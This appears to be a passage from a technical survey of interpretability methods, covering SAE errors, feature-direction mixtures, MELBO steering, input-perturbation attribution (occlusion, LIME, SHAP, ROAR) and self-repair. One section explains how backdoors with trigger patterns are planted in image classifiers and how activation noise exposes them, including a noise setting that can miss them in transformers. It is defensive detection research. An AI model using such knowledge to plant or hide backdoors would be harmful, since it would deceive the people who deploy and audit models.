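A dispute over the errors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also stems from the choice of baseline. An SAE's reconstruction of a state is some distance ε from the original. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing the state with its reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance. The errors seemed to be concentrated in directions to which the network was especially sensitive, which suggested that SAEs were missing something important.

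Lee and Heimersheim reproduced this result with isotropic noise. But much of the length of isotropic noise lies in directions along which real states hardly vary. When they instead moved the same distance ε along their difference directions, the damage was generally much closer to that from the reconstruction. At layer 6 the two were nearly equal for SAEs with a range of L0 values (the average number of latents active at once). At other layers the agreement varied considerably.

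So the errors no longer look exceptional for their size, at least in the middle of this one small model. They can still do harm, because ordinary differences between states also carry information. They also aren't random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a linear function of the original state can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length.

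The network's response to an SAE error also changes with the error's size, so measuring it at a single distance is not enough. Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the errors of end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output and not just its internal state. The effect on the output stayed small up to a length of about 50, then rose steeply. Two real states at this layer are about 82 apart on average, so the output was insensitive to these errors over more than half that distance.

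Pushing states along the directions of individual SAE latents that were inactive in the text always had more effect than isotropic noise, but sometimes had less effect than the difference directions, depending on the type of SAE and its L0. Latents from SAEs with a lower L0 had larger effects. Having more effect than isotropic noise is weak evidence that an SAE has found a feature the network uses, because differences between artificial states also have more effect than isotropic noise.

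### Comparing directions with their mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim asked whether the network is more sensitive to a candidate feature than to a mixture of two candidates. If so, the candidates are special in a way that general sensitivity to that part of the space would not explain.

Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B. At layer 2, they rotated the state at the last token of each of 30 short texts and measured how far the state at the second-to-last layer moved in response. For each direction, they took the median response over the texts and recorded the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest angle at which this median passed a threshold. The threshold for a pair of directions was half the largest response the weaker of the two could produce, so both were certain to reach it.

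They made the two directions perpendicular to the state and to each other, then tested mixtures of them. Let φ set the mixture, with 0° meaning only the first direction and 90° only the second. If the directions alone break the plateau at angles α₁ and α₂, and the mixture breaks it at α, they fitted the exponent p in

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

The sines measure how far each rotation moves the state sideways. Dividing by sin α₁ and sin α₂ removes any difference in how sensitive the network is to the two directions, so p describes only how the directions combine.

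Suppose both directions alone break the plateau at a sideways distance of 1. An even mixture of size s has s/√2 along each, so it breaks the plateau when

2·(s/√2)ᵖ = 1, or s = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

With p = 2, s is 1, so the mixture is as effective as either direction alone. With p = 2.4, s is about 1.06, so the mixture has to be 6% larger to have the same effect. If the plateau ends at 20° for each direction alone, it ends at 21.2° for the mixture. As p grows without limit, s approaches √2, the ratio of 0.42 to 0.3 in the threshold example.

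An exponent of 2 matters because it makes the response depend on a weighted sum of squares. If the weights are equal, every direction in the plane is equally effective. If they are unequal, a mixture of the two directions is more effective than the weaker one alone. A sum of squares also can't single out more independent directions than the space has dimensions, whereas superposition requires more features than dimensions. An exponent above 2 removes this limit.

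The study compared three kinds of candidate direction with three kinds of control. The contrastive directions were differences between the network's average internal states on matched prompts. They covered 14 concepts such as wealth and gender, as well as ten natural languages and nine programming languages. MELBO directions come from a search for pushes that change later layers as much as possible. The strictest controls were built like the contrastive directions, but by averaging differences between randomly paired texts, so that no concept separated the two sides.

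| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
| Most active SAE latents | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

The contrastive result is the most convincing because its interval is well clear of the controls, while MELBO's almost reaches 2 and overlaps with all three. The effect is small, since a p of 2.3 means an even mixture has to be only 5% larger, but the fitted curves typically missed the measured points by less than 2%. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated 40 contrastive pairs towards random directions, the median p fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

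They repeated the contrastive measurements in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Aya families. They also changed the layers, threshold, source of texts and measure of response, and tried adding vectors instead of rotating. The mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout. These checks don't show whether p also exceeds 2 for SAE and MELBO directions in the other models.

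### A model with known features

Nobody knows Gemma's true features, so the researchers also tested the method on a small artificial network whose features they did know. Its task is to remove Gaussian noise from an input with two active features. It has 1,024 neurons and four, eight or sixteen times as many features. Its connections are random, and the researchers tuned only a few settings, such as the strength of its input and output.

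Along the true features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as the test directions turned away from them. In one example with 8,192 features, the distortion broke the plateau at a size of 4.1 to 4.3 along single features, 4.70 along an even mixture and 5.93 along random directions. The fitted p in this example was 2.91. This predicts that a distortion along the mixture must be about 11% larger than one along a single feature to break the plateau, which is consistent with the measured sizes.

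When the test directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true features, p dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim infer that the contrastive directions in language models may be imperfect copies of features whose p is higher. The check shows that their method can detect error correction, but not that error correction is the only cause of a p above 2. They put little weight on the exact values because the artificial network is so unlike a language model.

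They also suggest another explanation, that natural states may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that later layers may move nearby states back onto it. A push towards French could then have more effect than one divided between French and Haskell simply because few natural states lie in the mixed direction. This explanation fits the wealth and gender pair less well, because texts about poor women are common, yet that pair also had a p of 2.40. Whatever the cause, the network responds differently to the contrastive directions than to the controls.

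### Searching for the most sensitive directions

The reverse approach starts without any candidates and searches for directions that change later layers the most. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced MELBO for this purpose. It adds a vector θ at an early layer and, in one of its recommended forms, uses gradient ascent to maximise

Σ ‖z(θ) − z(0)‖², with ‖θ‖ = R

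Here z(θ) is the state at a later layer with θ added, and the sum runs over prompts and token positions. The researcher fixes the length R in advance. Different random starting points can lead to different vectors, and the researcher can require each new vector to be perpendicular to those already found.

The size of the distortion, R, matters as much as its direction. Mack and Turner expected a small R to do nothing and a large R to produce gibberish, but in most of their examples an intermediate value gave fluent text that differed in meaning from the normal output. Random vectors of the same length usually did no more than reword the output. But a large change in later layers doesn't guarantee a meaningful change in the text. Most of the 32 vectors they trained on one prompt for Qwen-14B-Chat only reworded the model's usual answer.

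A faster variant uses only the slopes at the starting state. For a small θ, z(θ) − z(0) is approximately Jθ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that relates changes at the early layer to changes at the later one. The best directions are the right singular vectors of J with the largest singular values, and *Power steering* describes them as the solution to the linearised version of MELBO's objective. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026), Ayyub and Strand can find several of them in roughly 15 forward passes for each pair of layers.

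Slopes inside a plateau may be a poor guide to what happens beyond its edge. Mack tried a closely related calculation on one prompt with a smaller model, Qwen-1.8B, and the resulting directions did nothing interesting, however large the distortion. But Ayyub and Strand report useful steering vectors from Qwen3-14B, so the shortcut may work only in some models.

These searches find directions that later layers respond to strongly. They don't show that ordinary inputs ever move the state in those directions, or that each direction encodes a single property. One reader of Mack and Turner's post objected that such vectors may show how a network can be made to work rather than how it works now. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also searched for directions with a high p. They found directions that did not otherwise behave like features, and tentatively concluded that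 a p above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a feature.

### Choosing how far to push

If states lie in separate basins, a push along a useful direction can fail by stopping short of the next basin or by overshooting it. Finlayson and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by pushing states from English text towards Chinese, along the difference between the average states for the two languages. Their adaptive method chooses the size of the push for each state so that it lands where the speed is lowest in the neighbouring basin. The table gives the percentage of states for which the model's most likely next token was Chinese.

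| Size of the push | English Wikipedia | FineWeb (general web text) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference between averages | 59.2 | 58.6 |
| One size tuned on 1,000 Wikipedia states | 68.1 | 74.8 |
| Adaptive | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Best size for each state, found by trial | 79.1 | 82.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from tuning a single push size. The adaptive method closes about a tenth of the remaining gap on Wikipedia and two fifths on FineWeb. This supports the idea that the position of the basins affects the best push size, though most of the gap on Wikipedia must have another cause.

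## How does this compare with perturbing the input?

The experiments so far have changed the network's internal state and left the input alone. A more familiar way to find out what an answer depends on is to change the input. The researcher covers part of a picture or deletes a word, runs the network again, and measures how much the answer changes. This gives an attribution, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The method does not require access to the network's activations, and the scores are easy to read because they belong to pixels and words. But changing the input also changes the internal state, often in ways that ordinary inputs would not, so this method has some of the same problems.

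### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Occlusion hides one part of the input at a time. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes moving a grey square around a picture and recording the classifier's output at each position, to test whether the network had located the object or was relying on its surroundings.

Hiding one part at a time gives odd results when parts work together. Suppose a classifier scores how favourable a phrase is, and gives "not bad" a score of 2. The score is −1 with "bad" hidden, −3 with "not" hidden, and 0 with both hidden. Hiding "not" therefore lowers the score by 5, and hiding "bad" lowers it by 3. These drops add up to 8, although hiding both words lowers the score by only 2.

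LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, hides many combinations of parts, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The usual choice is a weighted sum:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_d z_d

Here zᵢ is 1 if part i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and φᵢ is the part's score. The fit is local, meaning that it gives more weight to versions closer to the original input. Suppose the intact phrase has weight 1, each version with one word hidden has weight ½, and the blank has weight ¼. The best fit then gives "not" a score of 3 and "bad" a score of 1. A weighted sum can't represent how the two words combine, so the fit is wrong even for the original phrase, giving 1.33 instead of 2.

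SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let N be the set of all d parts, and v(S) the network's output when only the parts in S are visible. The score of part i is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The first bracket is a weight. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains it as the probability that exactly the parts in S come before i when the parts are revealed in random order. The second bracket is what part i adds once the parts in S are visible. The example has only two orders. "Not" adds −1 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, an average of 2. "Bad" adds −3 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, an average of 0.

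| Method | Score of "not" | Score of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 5 | 3 |
| LIME, with the weights above | 3 | 1 |
| SHAP | 2 | 0 |

The SHAP scores add up to 2, the difference between the model's outputs for the whole phrase and the blank. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of this kind, only the Shapley value has this property and two others. One is that a part that is the same in the input and the blank gets a score of zero. The other is that a part's score never falls if the model changes so that the part adds at least as much to every subset as before.

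Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the output for every subset of the parts, which means 2^d outputs for d parts. For 20 parts, that is over a million outputs, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 parts. With more parts, researchers sample the subsets. One version, KernelSHAP, fits the same kind of weighted sum as LIME but weights the subsets so that the fit would give the exact Shapley values if it used all of them.

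The three sets of scores for "not bad" are all correct, since each method measures something different about the same network. Such disagreements are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Inputs unlike any in training

All three methods depend on the network's output for inputs with parts missing, but a network trained on whole photographs may never have been trained on one with a grey square covering part of it. Suppose two input numbers are always equal in the training data. Hiding one by setting it to zero turns (1, 1) into (1, 0), which never occurs in that data, so the network was not trained to give a sensible output for it. The researcher could instead fill the gap with a value that fits the visible parts, but this changes what the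 scores mean, and researchers disagree about which version of the Shapley value is right.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network loses just because altered images are unfamiliar. They trained ResNet-50 to 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour cut accuracy to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the images, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

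Their benchmark, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), therefore trains a new network before judging an attribution method:

1. Use the method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and average their test accuracy.

A larger drop in accuracy means a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three image collections. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than picking pixels at random, although all three seemed to work when the team skipped retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

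Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters with a small artificial dataset of 16 input features, only four of which carried information about the answer. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features (75% of the total) were gone.

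However, retraining changes the network under study. If the original network recognised dogs by their heads, a new one trained on headless dogs may learn to use the paws. Accuracy will then hardly fall, so a correct map of the pixels the original network used will score badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model from the original and that redundant inputs can hide an effect. ROAR is therefore better at measuring how much information a set of pixels holds about the class than at showing which pixels a particular network used.

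The benchmark also favours blurry maps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; newer workshop version, 2026). Blurring a map can't add information about the network, so it shouldn't improve the score. One likely reason it does is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a retrained network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but can't do this for a large continuous patch. This may also have helped SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects while the other methods removed pixels from all over the image.

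### A different objection to masked inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, questioned the usual argument that a drop in confidence might come from the unfamiliar input and not from the loss of information. They point out that for one trained network the cause is clear, because the researcher replaced some features and the output changed. They object to unfamiliar inputs for a different reason. People expect an explanation to tell them how the network learned to treat the features as evidence, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on accidents such as the random starting weights.

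Suppose you train BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explain its answers by replacing each word with the mask token, a placeholder for a missing word. Every explanation depends on the network's output when its input is only the mask token. That input never appeared in the classification data, so nothing the network learned from that data determines the output.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from a model's input. They removed the same random words with each method and measured the accuracy that remained, using ten trained copies each of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on two tasks. The two best methods were replacing the words with the mask token and blocking all attention to them. Replacing a word's embedding with zeros gave accuracy up to 10.45 percentage points lower than using the mask token. Averaging over plausible substitute words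 was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it produces the most natural text. A plausible substitute can change the meaning of a sentence, so low accuracy doesn't always mean that the input is unfamiliar to the model.

Their remedy was to train the network on incomplete inputs from the start. For each training text, they added a copy with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random, keeping the same label. Test accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points.

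This training also made it harder to find small sets of tokens that would keep the network confident in its answer. Hase and colleagues searched for such sets at random, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the ordinary network, the best sets they found made it slightly more confident than the full text did. In the network trained on incomplete texts, the best sets lowered confidence by 15.4 points. Many of the sets that seemed sufficient in the ordinary network must therefore have kept its confidence high because it responds erratically to fragments of text. On the same measure, random search beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons.

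The remedy suits someone who is about to train a model, but it doesn't help a researcher who has to explain an existing one, because the extra training would produce a different network.

### Repainting instead of masking

More recent work tries to remove evidence while keeping the picture realistic. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint the regions that an attribution map ranks highest, with the name of the classifier's second choice as the prompt. If the map is right, repainting those regions should change the classifier's prediction from its first choice to its second. The metric doesn't count changes to any other class.

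That condition rules out some misleading successes. Cohen and colleagues found that deleting or blurring random pixels often changed the predicted class while most of the picture was still visible, sometimes to an unrelated class such as "jigsaw puzzle". Tests based on deletion, blurring or average colours often failed to distinguish real attribution maps from random ones. The repainting test separated them more clearly, and its rankings agreed better with people's preferences in a user study.

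Agreement with people is weak evidence here, because a network may rely on things that people would not choose. The test may also be biased. Stable Diffusion handles isolated pixels badly, so Cohen and colleagues reduce each map to one value per patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which puts scattered maps at a disadvantage. SmoothGrad ranked first for convolutional networks in the older tests, while Grad-CAM or FullGrad came out ahead with repainting. Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference to scattered deletions producing unfamiliar images, but the reduction to patches may explain some of it.

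### States that no input can reach

Perturbing the input has a limitation that more realistic images would not remove. Suppose the early part of a network turns two input numbers into the state

h = (x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂)

and the late part outputs 2h₁ + h₃. For the input (1, 2), the state is (1, 2, 3) and the output is 5. Raising x₁ by 1 gives the state (2, 2, 4) and an output of 8. The output has risen by 3, but both h₁ and h₃ have changed, and no input can change h₃ alone. A researcher who distorts the state directly can raise h₃ by 1 and see the output rise by 1, then raise h₁ by 1 and see it rise by 2.

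Gurnee and colleagues changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal count of the characters on a line without changing the line. Perturbing the input could not do this, because the number of characters on a line changes only if the line does.

The same freedom can produce misleading results. Add a term to the late part, so that it now outputs

2h₁ + h₃ + 10·|h₃ − h₁ − h₂|

The new term is zero for every possible input, because h₃ always equals h₁ + h₂, so the two versions of the network always give the same output. But if you set h₃ to zero in the state (1, 2, 3), the first version outputs 2 and the second outputs 32. The distortion has activated a mechanism that never operates in normal use, an error that perturbing the input cannot cause.

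Unreachable states are common in real networks. Many networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z), so no input can make their activations negative, but added Gaussian noise often does. A language model's inputs are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so prompts of a given length can produce only finitely many states, while a push along a direction can be of any size.

Perturbing the input produces only reachable internal states, meaning states that some input causes, but these states can still be off-distribution. For example, a picture of random static or a photograph with 90% of its pixels missing puts the network in a state it would almost never enter on ordinary photographs.

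### Adding noise to every layer

Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, state the reachability argument in general terms. If f is the early part of the network, changing the input from x to x + ε moves the state from f(x) to f(x + ε). Every input perturbation therefore has the same effect as some internal distortion, but not every internal distortion can be produced by perturbing the input. For small changes, the state moves by approximately Jε, where J is the Jacobian of the early part. In the example above, Jε = (ε₁, ε₂, ε₁ + ε₂), which can never equal (0, 0, 1).

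Their method adds Gaussian noise with spread σ after every layer's activation function, runs the network many times on the same input, and records how often it predicts each class. They tested it on image classifiers, usually with 1,000 runs per input, but with 100 for ImageNet.

One experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. All the pictures of one class were removed, and that class's label was given to a random half of the pictures in another class. The two labels now covered the same kind of picture, so a network trained on this data should represent the two classes in nearly the same way. As activation noise increased, predictions for pictures with the original label shifted steadily towards the reassigned one. Adding noise to the pixels or the weights produced no consistent shift.

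In another experiment, Ren and colleagues trained networks on data with increasing shares of random labels. They then measured escape noise, the smallest σ at which the network changes its original prediction in at least half of the runs. The larger the share of random labels, the less activation noise it took to change a prediction. Again, noise in the pixels or the weights showed no consistent trend.

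These comparisons favour activation noise, but they don't isolate the effect of where the noise is added. Pixel noise was added once, and pixel values had to stay between 0 and 1, while activation noise was added after every layer without such limits. The reachability argument shows only that input noise is a special case of distorting activations in general, not of adding independent noise to every layer. Activation noise also wasn't always more informative, since both kinds of noise changed predictions more easily on unusual pictures than on typical ones.

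### When the noise drowns out the input

With enough activation noise, the predicted class stops depending on the picture. Ren and colleagues prove this for a network of ReLU layers by writing the final class scores as

s(x) = σu + e(x)

where u depends on the weights and the particular noise values, and no entry of e(x) is ever larger in size than some limit C. Suppose there are two classes, u is (3, 1) and C is 10. The noise puts the first class ahead by 2σ, and the input can close that gap by at most 20. Once σ is above 10, the first class wins whatever the input. New noise values give a different u, so repeated runs produce a spread of predictions that is a property of the network and not of any picture.

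Activation noise revealed backdoors. To plant a backdoor, an attacker alters some of the training data so that the network gives a chosen answer, the target class, whenever a trigger pattern appears in the input. Ren and colleagues tested five kinds of attack on three combinations of network and dataset. Under heavy activation noise, the backdoored networks predicted the target class in the great majority of runs, even though the pictures contained no trigger, while the predictions of clean networks remained spread over several classes. Heavy pixel noise also made the predictions independent of the picture, but they did not settle on the target class.

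The pattern was weaker in DeiT, a vision transformer. As the noise increased, its predictions first concentrated on the target class, then spread out again. Someone checking transformers with this method could therefore miss a backdoor by choosing the wrong noise level.

Escape noise measures how robust the network's prediction for a single picture is, and the heavy-noise result measures a bias of the whole network. Neither result identifies the direction or component responsible, because the noise disturbs every activation at once. Identifying it would require a targeted distortion.

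### Removing an input region from inside the network

Some methods start from a region of the input, as occlusion does, but remove its influence inside the network. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, developed one for convolutional networks, in which each activation depends on a small window of the layer before. The method works as follows:

1. Mark every pixel as visible (1) or hidden (0).
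2. After each convolution, calculate what share of each activation's window was visible.
3. Set the activation to zero if that share is no higher than a threshold τ, and pass the updated marks to the next layer.

The experiments used τ = 0, so an activation stayed on if any part of its window was visible. If two of a window's nine positions were visible, the activation would stay on and could carry some influence from the seven hidden positions. Chanchal and colleagues call this leakage. It is worst when the hidden pixels are scattered, because almost every window then contains both hidden and visible pixels.

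They used the method to find small sets of pixels that were enough for a network to keep its answer, then pasted each set onto 100 plain backgrounds and counted how often the network still gave the same answer. They tested three networks on three image collections, with 150 images from each. Sets found by Activation-Deactivation were usually the most robust, by 30% to 40% on average. When the backgrounds were photographs of other things, the networks kept their answers only about 20% of the time for sets that had to preserve at least 90% of the original confidence.

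No single masking colour was best for every network and dataset. The researchers used the Dice score, which is 1 when two sets are identical, to measure the overlap between sets of seemingly sufficient pixels. Sets found with different masking colours scored between 0.56 and 0.78 with each other, but at most 0.2 to 0.47 with those from Activation-Deactivation. Which pixels look sufficient therefore depends a good deal on how the researcher hides the rest.

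Chanchal and colleagues say that their method does away with masking values. It spares the researcher from choosing a colour, but it still replaces values, setting activations in the internal layers to zero instead of changing pixels. A photograph would rarely leave a large area of a layer with no activity. The good results on plain backgrounds show that zero is a useful replacement in these networks, but they don't establish that the resulting states are natural.

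Transformers allow a more direct approach, because information moves between tokens only through attention. *AtMan* (2023) suppresses attention to chosen tokens and measures how the prediction changes. A stricter version blocks attention to the removed tokens entirely, and was among the best-performing ways to remove words in Hase and colleagues' comparison. Blocking attention in every layer prevents anything computed at those tokens from reaching the others, but if only a late layer blocks it, the other tokens may already have copied the information.

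Suppressing attention to one token increases attention to the others, because the attention weights must add up to 1. If a position gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three tokens and the researcher blocks the first, the other two weights become 0.6 and 0.4. The measured effect therefore includes both the loss of the first token's information and the doubled weight on the other two.

### The same answer by another route

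Input perturbation can also mislead because the network may reach the expected answer through a different internal calculation. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025). They studied the insertion test, which starts from a blank image, reveals pixels in the order an attribution map ranks them, and averages the probability of the original class along the way. A high score is supposed to mean that the map found the evidence the network used.

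They built a method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), that adjusts a map by gradient descent to get the highest possible insertion score. To see whether its maps relied on the network's usual features, they zeroed channels in a late layer while the network processed the intact image. At each step they removed the channel whose loss lowered the probability of the original class most, until that probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with the same channels zeroed and calculated

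ρ = (insertion score with the channels zeroed) / (normal insertion score)

A ρ near 1 means that the network gives the answer from the revealed pixels without the features that supported it on the whole image. The table gives results for 3,000 ImageNet images per network, with VGG-16 first and ResNet-50 second in each cell.

| Attribution map | Insertion score | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| RISE (random masks) | 0.431 / 0.480 | 0.357 / 0.382 |
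| Grad-CAM | 0.453 / 0.563 | 0.388 / 0.433 |
| EQO | 0.729 / 0.849 | 0.793 / 0.822 |
| EQO with ClipGrad, strict version | 0.512 / 0.590 | 0.360 / 0.422 |
| EQO with ClipGrad, looser version | 0.566 / 0.626 | 0.423 / 0.458 |

EQO has by far the best insertion scores, but zeroing the channels that matter most on the intact image still leaves about 80% of each score. Zeroing the same number of random channels left every method's score almost unchanged, with ρ around 0.995, so the lower values for the other maps come from losing those particular channels.

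In a second check, Zhang and McMillan ran EQO on entirely black pictures and asked for a particular class. In the five convolutional networks they tested, it succeeded for 92.8% to 100% of the requested classes. A black picture contains no evidence for any of them, so the masking itself must have created patterns that the networks recognised.

Their remedy, ClipGrad, changes the optimisation. Its strict version discards any part of the gradient that would move an activation further from its value on the intact image. This reduced the success rate on black pictures to 0.1% or less in all the networks, but it also lowered the insertion score.

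The evidence for rerouting comes from a method designed to maximise the insertion score. Ordinary maps such as Grad-CAM had much lower values of ρ, so the result gives more reason to distrust the insertion test than to distrust those maps. The measure also has weaknesses, since zeroing channels can create unnatural states and replacing them with their mean sometimes gave ratios above 1. In a vision transformer, a version of ρ based on image patches was 0.453 for EQO and slightly higher for two established methods, so it did not distinguish EQO from them. The black-picture check still did, with a success rate of 99.5%.

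Internal distortions can have the same fault, as in the subspace patching illusion. Checking only the output would not reveal it in either case.

### Choosing between them

Perturbing the input is the natural way to find which words or regions an answer depends on, and often the only way when a company provides access only to a model's outputs. Occlusion can show that a classifier uses the grass around a dog, but not whether the network represents the grass as a colour, a texture or an outdoor scene. Distorting candidate features could distinguish these possibilities, but the researcher first has to find the features and work out what they represent. Some methods, such as the information bottleneck, combine the two approaches by distorting activations and reporting the result as a map of the input.

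| Method | What is scored | Access needed | Cost for one input | Readability | Source of unrealistic states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Regions or words | Inputs and outputs | One run per part | High | Grey squares and missing words |
| LIME and SHAP | Regions or words | Inputs and outputs | Often hundreds or thousands of runs | High, but scores depend on the weighting | Inputs with many parts missing |
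| Activation-Deactivation | Regions | Activations | One run per mask tested | High | Zeroed areas inside the network, and leakage at their edges |
| AtMan | Tokens | Attention calculations | One run per token or group of tokens | High | Attention moved to the remaining tokens |
| APEX | The stability of a prediction, or a bias of the whole network | Activations in every layer | 100 to 1,000 runs | A number or a spread of classes, with no features identified | Noise that no input would cause |
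| Distorting a component or direction | Internal components or features | Activations, and gradients for fast estimates | One run per candidate, or a few passes to estimate them all | Low until someone works out what the target represents | Combinations of activations that no input would cause |

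## Why can a network lose a feature it uses and still give the same answer?

Most of the experiments so far distort one part of a network at a time and treat a small effect as a sign that the part matters little. That inference can be wrong because another part may already supply the same information (redundancy), or because later parts may respond in a way that offsets the distortion (compensation).

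### Two parts that share the work

Suppose two activations, a and b, both equal 1 on a normal run, and ablation sets them to 0. The table compares three possible late parts of the network, all of which output 1 on the normal run and 0 when both activations are ablated. "Restoring a" means setting a back to 1 in the run where both are ablated.

| Output | Loss from removing a | Loss from removing b | Loss from removing both | Gain from restoring a | Shapley value of a |
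|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| (a + b)/2 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |

When the late part takes the max, the losses from removing each activation separately add up to 0, although removing both removes the entire output. When it takes the min, the separate losses add up to 2, twice the loss from removing both. They add up to the loss from removing both only when the late part takes the average.

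The Shapley value, used earlier to score parts of the input, can also divide credit among internal parts. With two parts, each part's value is the average of the loss from removing it and the gain from restoring it alone. Parts a and b get one half each in all three cases, so their values don't show what a distortion would do. Removing a changes nothing in the first case, destroys the output in the second and halves it in the third.

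The loss from removing *a* minus the gain from restoring it is −1 for max, 1 for min and 0 for the average. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference an interaction, because it measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. The paper proves that the interaction can be larger when the original and replacement activations are farther apart.

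In real models, the interaction can be large enough to change how components rank in importance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the noising and denoising effects of every attention head in GPT-2 small on the two-name sentences (IOI). The rank correlation between the two effects was 0.92 when the second prompt only swapped the names, and 0.51 when it differed more. In GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15, so the two procedures gave almost unrelated rankings of the heads.

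### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The max and min examples are the OR and AND gates from the comparison of noising and denoising. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type, the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes independently, as in the average. The paper uses the three types to describe how a circuit's edges combine at the component that receives them.

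Noising can miss OR gates and denoising can miss AND gates, but both detect ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues therefore run the same search both ways and compare the resulting circuits:

- an edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate;
- an edge found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate;
- an edge found by both belongs to an ADDER gate.

The two circuits need to have about the same number of edges. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and these will look like parts of AND gates. Running both searches takes roughly twice as much computation as running one, but far less than testing combinations of edges.

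To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges leading into the same component of GPT-2 small. Removing a second edge did little further damage at AND gates but much more at ADDER gates. Removing one edge of an OR gate had little effect, but this is weak confirmation because the edge was labeled OR for its small effect under noising. The heads' known functions are better evidence, since OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

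The method doesn't reveal how many gates of each type a network contains. A greedy search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while a learned mask found far more ADDER edges. The combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour no better than ordinary ones, but removing them did more damage because they included more of the alternative routes.

### The Hydra effect and self-repair

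Later components compensate by changing what they do. To measure this, researchers compare a component's direct effect on a logit with how much that logit falls when they ablate the component. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair.

The team that worked out the IOI circuit found that when they ablated the name movers, other heads, which they called backup name movers, copied the name instead. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. On 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated whole layers by replacing their activations with those from other prompts. After they ablated an attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the model's preferred answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that answer's score, also lowered it less. For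 the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

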